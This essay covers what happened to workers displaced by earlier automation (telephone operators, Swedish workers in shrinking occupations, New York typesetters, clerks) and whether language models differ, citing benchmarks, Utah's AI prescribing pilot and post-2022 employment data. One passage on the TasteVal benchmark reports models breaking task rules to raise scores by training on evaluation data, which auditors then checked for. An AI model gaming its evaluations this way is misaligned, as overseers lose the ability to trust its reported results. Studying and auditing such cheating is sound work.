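The United States has gained accountants and lost accounting clerks since 1980, but probably few of the new accountants were former clerks, since becoming an accountant normally requires a degree. Employment counts show how many people work in an occupation each year, but not where they came from or where those who left went. The number of clerks would have fallen by the same amount whether those who left had retired comfortably or spent years out of work. Finding out what happened to them requires studies that follow individual workers.

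Studies of what happened to displaced drafters, typists or bookkeepers, or to newcomers to those jobs, are hard to find. In 1982 GAO found no recent comprehensive study of any workers displaced by automation, and no data on people who had trained for a field before automation reduced the number of jobs in it. The best evidence comes from similar cases, especially telephone operators, Swedish workers in a wide range of shrinking occupations, and New York typesetters.

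### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years, telephone companies installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving more than half of the network, so callers there could dial for themselves.

Cities switched to dial telephone service at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used these differences to compare 2,846 small and medium-sized cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. After a switch, the number of young women working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

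*When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (Arora, 2026) confirms that automation reduced the number of operators, but finds the result only about a third as robust as the published analysis suggests. The number of operators had already been rising faster in the cities that were about to automate. The published analysis hid part of that rise by adjusting for each city's population in the same year, because growing cities gained both people and operators.

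Feigenbaum and Gross traced the operators themselves from one census to the next. Many women of that period changed their names when they married, which makes them difficult to trace, so the researchers matched census records to family trees on a genealogy website. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, both in cities that switched and in cities that did not.

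Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Among those who still had jobs, the switch raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. These effects would probably have been larger if fewer women had stopped working anyway as they grew older and married. The pay comparison uses typical earnings in each occupation, so it misses pay cuts among women who stayed in the same occupation.

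Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, which the US Women's Bureau published in 1933. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, in offices or on private switchboards. The other 27, more than a third, were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and later earned less.

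Women who reached working age after the switch did better. The share of women aged 16 to 25 who had a job hardly changed. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often went into office jobs that paid about as well as the telephone company, while teenagers were more likely to go into lower-paid restaurant work.

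The finding on employment is uncertain because its margin of error is slightly larger than the loss of operators' jobs. The recovery depended on other employers wanting more staff, and it was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

### Workers in shrinking occupations in Sweden

A telephone exchange could replace its operators almost overnight, whereas CAD and word processors spread over decades. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) studies slower changes of this kind. It covers about 877,000 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 and working in 1985, and adds up what each earned until 2013. It counts an occupation as declining if its American equivalent lost more than a quarter of its jobs between 1984 and 2016. Typists and drafters were among the American occupations that declined sharply, but the study pools results across occupations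 as different as welding and butchery, so it has no separate figure for typists or drafters.

Over the 28 years, people who started in declining occupations earned 2 to 5 percent less than similar people who started in other occupations, and were employed for two to six fewer months. The 2 percent figure comes from comparing workers in similar occupations and industries. The earnings losses are relative to other workers, whose earnings were rising, so they do not mean that people's pay fell.

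Losses varied widely within each occupation. Workers who began in the lowest-paid third of a declining occupation lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and more than a year of employment. Edin and colleagues explain this with a model in which people who earn little in one occupation would also struggle to find work in another. A weak typist, for example, tends to move only after losing the job, while a good one can move to a better job before the typing pool closes.

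Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time and state retraining for just under a tenth. People aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost slightly more working time than the younger group, about half of it because they retired a little earlier. Much of the adjustment came through people changing occupations, which would have been common anyway. Only 29 percent of the main group were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013. Starting in a declining occupation made workers 4.5 to 11 percentage points less likely to still be in it than similar workers in other occupations.

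Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on helping people change jobs, which may have limited the losses. The same researchers found similarly modest average losses in American data, but with more uncertainty.

### Typesetters in New York

About 1,000 typesetters in New York City lost their jobs in the late 1970s, when printers brought in computerised typesetting. More than 600 of them had to look for work in other fields, and the rest retired. Researchers later contacted 44 and found that many either had not gone back to work or had menial jobs.

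GAO, which reported the study, describes the 44 as unemployed typesetters, so the group probably left out many who had quickly found good work. The study therefore can't show how many of the 600 did badly, but it does help explain why retraining helped so little. A typesetter could earn $20,000 a year or more, too much to qualify for most of the main federal training programme, which mainly prepared people for low-paid entry-level jobs. The financial aid was also too small to support a household while someone attended classes. Manufacturers of the new machines offered courses, often free, but apparently only to workers their employers intended to keep. A comparable study in Washington, D.C., found similar problems.

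Typesetters were more like drafters than typists because they had spent years learning a well-paid skill. The Swedish averages are a poor guide to what happens to someone who suddenly loses such a job in middle age, when other employers do not want the skill.

### How an occupation shrinks

Employers can avoid most layoffs by leaving vacancies unfilled, as *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960) shows. It is the closest thing to a study of bookkeeping staff, and covers 20 large American offices that had installed computers for work such as payroll and billing. The affected units employed about 2,800 people, more than 80 percent of them in jobs such as posting, checking records, filing or operating tabulating machines.

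A year after the computer arrived, these units had about 25 percent fewer staff, but the offices had laid off only nine people. About a third of the employees who had been there before had moved to another position in the same office. Nearly a sixth had quit, retired, died or taken leave, and most of the rest were still in their original positions.

The offices had several advantages. They spent nearly three years preparing, and most cut back on hiring during that time. Clerical work was growing and staff turnover was high. The affected units made up only about 5 percent of each office's staff on average, so there were many other positions to move people into. A small firm that buys an accounting package for its only bookkeeper doesn't have other positions like these.

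Rough arithmetic shows how far the four occupations could have shrunk in the same way. If workers' ages are evenly spread over a 40-year career, 2.5 percent retire each year. The number of American drafters fell by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2025, and the number of accounting clerks by about 1 percent a year from 1980 to 2018. Retirement alone could have covered both declines and left room for some hiring. The number of typists fell by almost 6 percent a year between 1980 and 2000, which is too fast for retirement alone to explain, but ordinary turnover could have covered it. If a sixth of a typing pool left each year, as in Weinberg's offices, and the employer hired nobody, the pool would shrink by half in under four years.

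This shows that mass layoffs were not necessary, but some workers did lose their jobs. Averages over decades hide sudden job losses, such as those among drafters during the 2007 to 2009 recession. People are also less likely to quit when other jobs are scarce.

Less is known about the actual mix in each occupation. Employers tended to retrain their own drafters on CAD, and in Kaplinsky's study contract drafters lost work first. No study like Weinberg's covers the small firms that bought accounting packages in the 1980s and 1990s. Nobody seems to have counted how many typists became secretaries, found other work or stopped working, and little is known about what became of most of the human computers at Langley.

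Older workers had particular difficulty. Economists Péter Hudomiet and Robert Willis compared the computer skills of older and younger American workers with the skills their occupations required. According to the World Economic Forum's *How have tech changes affected older workers?* (2021), older workers' skills fell furthest short in the 1980s and early 1990s, just as personal computers reached most offices, and the gap had disappeared by the mid-2010s. Some older typists and drafters may have retired sooner than they wanted because of it.

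Most of the unions that GAO contacted required employers to lay off the newest staff first, and several tried to have employers cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled. Both practices protect established workers, but they can leave younger workers without jobs they would otherwise have kept or found. Counts of layoffs miss those who were never hired. The telephone study suggests that such people can usually find other work, though the youngest may earn less.

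### Routes into the professions

Besides paying wages, junior jobs may let people without a degree work their way into a profession, and they give future professionals practice in its basic tasks.

The route from drafting into engineering was probably narrow even before CAD. An American tracer could rise to chief draftsman, but becoming an engineer usually took a degree. CAD may even have brought drafters closer to engineering for a time, when they took on some of the engineers' design work.

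Judging by Weinberg's figures, clerks seldom got the skilled jobs that computers created in their own offices. The 20 offices filled 915 new positions in programming, operating and managing the machines. They filled more than 80 percent of them from their existing staff, but only 52 people came from the units whose work the computer had taken over. Most of those 52 had been doing administrative, accounting or tabulating work, not basic record-keeping. The typical new programmer was a man aged 25 to 34 with some college education. However, nearly a third of the staff in the affected units rose to a higher grade within the year, though some would have been promoted anyway.

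The evidence on secretaries is more about careers within office work than about promotion to manager. In *More than 1.6 million secretarial and administrative-assistant jobs have vanished since 2000*, Feintzeig describes the executive assistant's job as a solid career path for women without college degrees. That path has narrowed, since employers in Dillender and Forsythe's study asked for more education when they adopted new software. But fewer secretarial jobs do not necessarily mean fewer women in management, because women who would once have become secretaries may have gone to university instead.

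In 1986 the National Research Council panel expected minority women, older women and women with little education to find these changes hardest. Later evidence broadly supports the concern about age and education, but the differences between men and women are less simple. The collapse in typing jobs affected almost only women, while most American drafters were men. In Sweden, women in declining occupations lost more working time than men but less in earnings.

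The loss of practice could affect people with degrees too. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) sets out a model in which novices learn by working for experts. If a machine does the novices' tasks, an expert can save money by taking on fewer novices, but this leaves fewer skilled people later. Novices would gain from the training, but their wages cannot fall below zero to pay for it, so the expert may choose the machine even when the later loss is greater than the saving. In the model, experts may also need more novices in total if automation lets them run more projects, even with fewer novices on each.

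The four episodes only partly test this model. Architecture graduates used to learn by preparing working drawings, and accountants and engineers learned partly by doing arithmetic. Software took over much of that practice, yet the numbers of accountants and engineers kept growing, so both professions must have found other ways to train people. Those numbers do not measure how much the newcomers learned, and Ivatury Raju's warning about early-career engineers gives some reason to doubt that they learned as much as their predecessors.

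## Are language models the same kind of tool?

The earlier tools left decisions to people such as drafters, engineers and accountants. Language models can now make some of those decisions, and researchers disagree about how much difference that makes.

### Two views

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks, so patients will benefit much sooner only if somebody also finds a faster way to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the general case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which counts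 even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

The slow spread of CAD supports this view. If language models are another power tool, their effect on an occupation will depend on how much demand for its work grows, how firms divide the tasks and who is responsible for the result.

Autor and Thompson give the best version of the opposing argument in *Beyond Job Displacement*, though they do not fully commit to it. It starts from the fact that computers used to need explicit rules. People cannot write down the rules for many things they do, such as recognising a friend's face in an old baby photograph or making a persuasive argument. As the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi put it in 1966, "we know more than we can tell". People kept doing those tasks, which became a larger part of engineers' and accountants' work.

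AI learns from examples, so nobody has to write the rules. An older diagnostic program that weighed ten variables could never detect that an eleventh mattered, but a machine learning system can. Engineers and accountants may therefore have kept their jobs because earlier software could only follow rules that people had written, a limit that AI doesn't have.

Working alongside the tool may also be temporary. For a short time, teams of a person and a computer played better chess and Go than either could alone, but then the programs improved so much that the teams became obsolete. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way. They do not predict this for work in general, and are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

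Both sides expect AI to become very capable. They disagree about whether people will still provide the judgement and direction in skilled work, and for how long.

### Range of tasks

Each of the older programs did one kind of work. The spreadsheet was the most flexible, but somebody had to write the formulas.

A single language model can work in fields that have little in common. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 general-purpose models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a paper by James Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4's research designs 9 percent of the time, but usually preferred those of models released in 2026. Models from the same two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also design machine learning experiments and write software.

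The breadth of language models matters because workers used to fall back on tasks their software could not do. A word processor helped a secretary only with typing, but a language model can also answer messages and arrange meetings.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well models do on tasks with easily checked results and how well they do on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

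### Who directs the work

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose experiments as well as experts can, using eight problems from AI research, such as selecting better training data for a model. A person or a model described an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, ran it and reported the results, and the person or model then chose the next experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one AI chip. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

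The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard. At that ratio, the model would take about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours. The margin of error on the ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, doubled about every 15 months.

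Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found something similar in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents to reduce measurable faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

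In both studies, people had already chosen the problem and supplied a way to measure success. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their problems to see how much it mattered. Without it, Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. Four problems are too few for a reliable result, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a truly new component. But the human submissions had none either, so the problems may not have required invention.

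Choosing what to work on may be harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to pick the better one in each pair. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper estimates that another human researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. The researchers' preferences are the only standard, so a model with better judgement than theirs would also lose marks when it disagreed with them.

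*IdeaTaste* (2026) used a different standard, comparing more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers that researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models took up many of the same topics but rarely the same concrete approaches. When expert reviewers judged the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, the models' proposals fell furthest behind the human papers on chance of success.

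In Hall and Myers's test, models also mostly chose weaker questions than Snyder did, even when the models' designs were better. But the human graders disagreed about which questions were good, so some of what experts call judgement may be a matter of taste, with no right answer.

The evidence that models can direct work towards a set goal is stronger than the evidence that they cannot choose goals. The ability to direct work is still a large change from the older tools. NASTRAN left the engineer to design the mesh, choose the loads and decide what to try next. An equally capable engineering agent would do all three, while people would decide what was worth building.

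### Speed and cost of adoption

Early CAD systems were too expensive for small offices, but language models run on computers that most offices already have. An attempt at one of Jaffe and Sherburn's problems cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, both including computing. The experts used a coding agent too, so most of the difference is the experts' pay.

The price of the tool is therefore a much weaker obstacle than it was for CAD. But at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for the experts' salaries, two and a half hours of checking would cost more than the model's whole attempt. A firm's savings depend on how much checking it does, and range from nothing if an expert has to repeat the work to almost the full cost of an expert's work if the firm trusts the result unchecked.

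Firms also need time to reorganise, even when the tool is cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that where mistakes can endanger people, adoption has lagged decades behind invention. Even so, firms could adopt language models faster than they adopted CAD if they start with tasks where mistakes do little harm.

### How errors are found

With the older programs, most mistakes were the user's, and somebody could find them by tracing a number back to its source or checking the result independently. An agent also chooses the method and interprets the result, so it can make mistakes in those steps too. The strongest human researchers in Jaffe and Sherburn's test began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment. If repeated runs differ by two points, a one-point gain in a single run is weak evidence of improvement. Fable 5.1, a leading model,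 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

A model can also get a good score by breaking the task's rules. The most common violation was training on the data meant for checking progress, which is like practising on the exam paper. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model audit every submission, then checked each suspected violation themselves. The audit flagged none of the newest models' final submissions, and they believe this is partly because they designed the tasks carefully to prevent cheating. An ordinary office would probably write its instructions less carefully.

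Auditing works best where there is a definite result to check, and a research proposal has nothing like a bookkeeper's trial balance. Even after discussing their disagreements, experienced researchers would match the answers in Baig and colleagues' collection only about three quarters of the time. If a firm uses a model for this kind of work, people may disagree about whether it made a mistake.

### Who is legally responsible

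A licensed engineer is responsible for a building's design even when a program did the calculations. In October 2026, Utah began testing a similar arrangement in medicine, in which an AI system from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, which takes 10 to 15 minutes. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

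Physicians review less of the work at each stage:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician |

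Before the system can move to the next stage, it has to agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state has to approve the move in writing.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that every prescription goes out under the licence of a physician, who is legally the prescriber and remains responsible throughout. Nolla must insure against the AI's mistakes or set aside its own money for claims. It cannot broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and patients keep their usual right to sue for malpractice.

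The physician's role is still quite different from the engineer's. An engineer who seals a design should have supervised the analysis, but in the third stage, the physician named on a prescription may never have looked at the case. If a prescription is wrong but causes no side effect or referral, the chance that a physician reviews it could be as low as one in ten. If the system issues 500 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong in this way, a random 10 percent sample would miss all five about 59 percent of the time.

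Legal responsibility also does not guarantee much work. The law still requires a responsible physician in the third stage, but apart from problem cases, physicians' reviews may fall twentyfold, from two per prescription in the first stage to one for every ten prescriptions in the third.

Critics had objected to this approach before the acne pilot began. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend an earlier programme that let AI renew prescriptions, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*. The next month, the advocacy group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

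Utah lets Nolla's system prescribe only low-risk medicines that patients put on their skin, and the system cannot treat children, pregnant patients or severe acne. After a severe reaction or a critical failure, physicians must go back to reviewing every prescription. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. If other regulators follow the same principle, AI may take over low-risk professional work long before it is allowed to design bridges without close supervision.

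### If the tool can do only some of the remaining tasks

The explanations of the earlier cases still work if people keep part of the job, but they may predict different outcomes for workers in the same occupation. Autor and Thompson apply their idea of expertise to software engineers. AI takes over senior engineers' simpler tasks, such as routine debugging, which leaves them more time for design and should raise their pay. For junior engineers, writing working code is the expert part of the job. If AI does it, their pay should fall, although more people may be able to enter the occupation.

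They make a similar argument about medicine. Physicians' pay may fall if AI can diagnose patients, because diagnosis is among their most expert tasks. Nurse practitioners could earn more if the law allowed them to use AI to do work that only physicians do now. Accountants and engineers did not face the physicians' problem because the older software left them the harder tasks.

Demand also matters more as the tool does more of the work. Suppose a job used to take ten hours of human labour, the tool costs almost nothing, and competition passes all the savings on to customers. This is how employment would change at two price elasticities of demand:

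| Human hours left in each job | Employment if elasticity is 0.5 | Employment if elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 of its old level | 1.41 times its old level |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.24 times |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.16 times |
| 0 | None | None |

The gains in the last column become less plausible further down the table. If Bessen is right that demand becomes less elastic as a product gets cheaper, an occupation could grow while AI does half of its work and shrink once AI does nine tenths of it. Early job growth would therefore not show that an occupation is safe.

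### If it can do all of them

Once the work takes no human hours, more demand for it no longer protects jobs. Customers might buy a hundred times as much analysis without creating work for a single analyst. There is also no human work left whose difficulty could raise or lower pay.

Customers stop needing a specialist when a tool lets them do the work themselves. That explanation fit typists best, and it is the one that still holds for language models. It would also apply to workers whom the older tools did not displace, such as structural engineers. If an AI agent can reliably build the structural model and evaluate the results, the client needs an engineer only where the law requires one. In Utah, patients can already use a phone to get acne treatment without seeing a dermatologist, although physicians still supervise.

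Displaced workers would then depend on new kinds of work. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that had not existed in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. They reject the idea that the amount of expertise to master is fixed, but warn that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose skills lost value. A tool that learns from examples may learn the new tasks soon after people invent them, which neither CAD nor the spreadsheet could do.

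Autor and Thompson suggest that people may still decide which problems AI should solve and what values it should serve. The tests of research judgement give this some support, since models seem to trail people most at choosing good problems. However, this does not show how many people could make a living from such decisions, because one person might direct work that used to employ a whole department.

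In Autor and Thompson's most pessimistic scenario, machines do everything better and more cheaply, and most people have no labour worth selling. Workers now receive about 60 percent of the value that rich economies produce. Autor and Thompson therefore propose giving everyone a share in productive assets from birth, so that people would receive some of the income from the machines that replaced them. They think this would be worth doing even if human work keeps its value. They argue that a sharp fall in workers' share of national income could lead to a crisis in democratic countries well before machines do all the work.

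## What has happened to skilled work since language models arrived?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, American employment in the occupations that language models could affect most has kept growing, though a little more slowly than in others. The clearest change is that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for those occupations. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

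### Exposure, speed and jobs

Many headlines about AI and jobs are based on exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Researchers usually produce these scores by rating written descriptions of tasks. In a study that Autor and Thompson reproduce in lecture slides from March 2026, language models were relevant to about 14 percent of the tasks in an average occupation, or about twice that if firms also built software around them.

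Exposure scores depend heavily on method. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven sets and finds marked differences. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) points out that even a perfect score would identify only which workers are exposed, not what exposure does to them. Autor and Thompson complain that economists habitually treat exposure as job loss. Their theory predicts that an occupation can gain jobs when a machine takes over its hardest tasks.

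Studies of speed are more informative because researchers observe people using the tool. In a large field study of customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity on average, and much more for novices than for experienced staff, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026). But an employer can use faster work to serve more customers or to hire fewer people, and only records of jobs, hours and pay show which happened.

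### Young workers in the United States

The best-known records come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure and compares workers of the same age. The first version appeared in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision extends the data to June 2026.

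After November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The change came from employers hiring fewer young workers into the most exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs in California among exposed workers with degrees. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, now use unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job losses in the state. Base pay followed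 similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, although the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model Claude hand over a task or get help with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these data to compare occupations. Where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, young people's employment grew about 10 percentage points less. Getting help had no clear link with young people's employment, and was associated with slightly more jobs for workers over 40. This is consistent with AI substituting for beginners and complementing experienced staff, but the data cover only one company's users.

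The effect on total employment is small, because this age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. Employment at the ADP firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated in January 2026 that if all the decline in employment among young, highly exposed workers had turned into unemployment, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

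The 19 percent figure may also overstate the national gap. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in the government's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration.

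### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

The US central bank began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms expand less. According to the think tank Brookings, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI were already falling in 2022, before ChatGPT, and think interest rates fit that timing better than AI does. The Stanford research institute SIEPR adds that firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic, and that the AI models of 2022 could do very little.

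Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates are a poor explanation for why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. Their August revision tests this and other explanations. The table shows how far young people's employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind that in the least exposed fifth, after allowing for each explanation. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

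| Allowing for | Gap at ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | −1 to 20 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss what higher rates did to office jobs. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall, which is stronger evidence that rates don't explain it.

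Controlling for education halves the gap. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require degrees, so something else that hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, would look much like an effect of AI. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. They also found that exposed occupations with few graduates lost young workers, which poor university teaching cannot explain.

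Pandemic over-hiring explains part of the fall. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points erased the earlier gain by November 2022, and the other 17 took it well below its pre-pandemic level.

Remote work is harder to rule out. It may make beginners less valuable, because they learn more slowly away from their colleagues. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakened considerably once they allowed for remote work. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) describes the remaining AI effect as often indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not find this weakening in the payroll data, even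 when they follow the same method as closely as they can. One possible reason is that they define junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler use the seniority of the role.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

ADP's records do not show who uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked about 25,000 Danish workers, in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces, whether they used AI chatbots. They linked the answers from this late 2024 survey to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared how the earnings of chatbot users and non-users changed after November 2022.

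Chatbot users earned about 9 percent more if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 percent more if not, but these differences existed before chatbots did and stayed the same afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent in either direction. The 2025 version of their study ruled out effects above 1 percent (FlowingData, 2025), so the newer estimate is slightly less precise but leads to the same conclusion. Daily users and people who reported large time savings did no better.

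The time savings were modest. Even where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff to use them, only 19 percent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Saving one hour in an eight-hour day is a productivity ratio of about 1.14:1, compared with about 3:1 for CAD. Workers may also overestimate what they save. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and some had new tasks. About a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Teachers, for example, had to detect homework that pupils had written with AI.

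The Danish study also raises the most serious doubt about the American findings. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. If AI were replacing beginners, their employment should have fallen fastest at the workplaces that used it most.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters could miss some of AI's effect, because firms may hire fewer beginners if they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they use it yet. *Execution and Evaluation* also describes an American study of résumés that did find a difference between firms. Junior employment fell by about 9 percent, relative to other firms, at firms that had advertised for staff to integrate generative AI, while senior employment did not fall. However, firms that create such jobs probably differ from others in more than their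 use of AI, and many firms use chatbots without hiring anyone to install them.

The Danish records end in December 2024, so they measure the effects of early chatbots. They cannot show what agents have done since.

### Unemployment and the wider economy

Recent graduates have a higher unemployment rate than workers overall, and many blame AI for their trouble finding work (Gaines 2026, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*). In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked whether recent graduates' unemployment had risen in summer 2026. They used monthly government household survey data on graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. Because this group's unemployment is always higher in summer, by nearly two percentage points, they compared June to August with the same months in the previous four years.

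The study found no significant rise in unemployment among young graduates, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result. The study did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

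However, the survey covers few people in such a narrow group, so it could miss a modest increase in unemployment. Graduate unemployment can also hold steady while the jobs graduates trained for become scarcer, if they settle for jobs in less exposed occupations. Women who would once have become telephone operators similarly went into restaurants and offices.

Broader studies have found little effect on employment. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of American occupations was changing slightly faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but Brookings notes that this faster change began before ChatGPT. Yale's October 2026 analysis still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research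 Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Anthropic (2026), which sells language models, also found limited evidence of any effect so far.

Hiring is slow overall. American employers added only 29,000 jobs in September 2026, while unemployment was 4.2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring instead of causing layoffs. But slow hiring hurts newcomers most whatever its cause, because people who already have jobs can keep them.

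### Accountants, clerks and secretaries

The Danish survey included accountants and office clerks, and neither group's earnings changed significantly, though the estimates for single occupations have wide margins of error. Murray's finding that accountants who use AI can support more clients is evidence that they work faster, but it doesn't show whether firms will take on more clients or employ fewer accountants. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* warns against treating the payroll results as a forecast for accounting, because firms may keep their teams the same size and do more work, or more thorough work.

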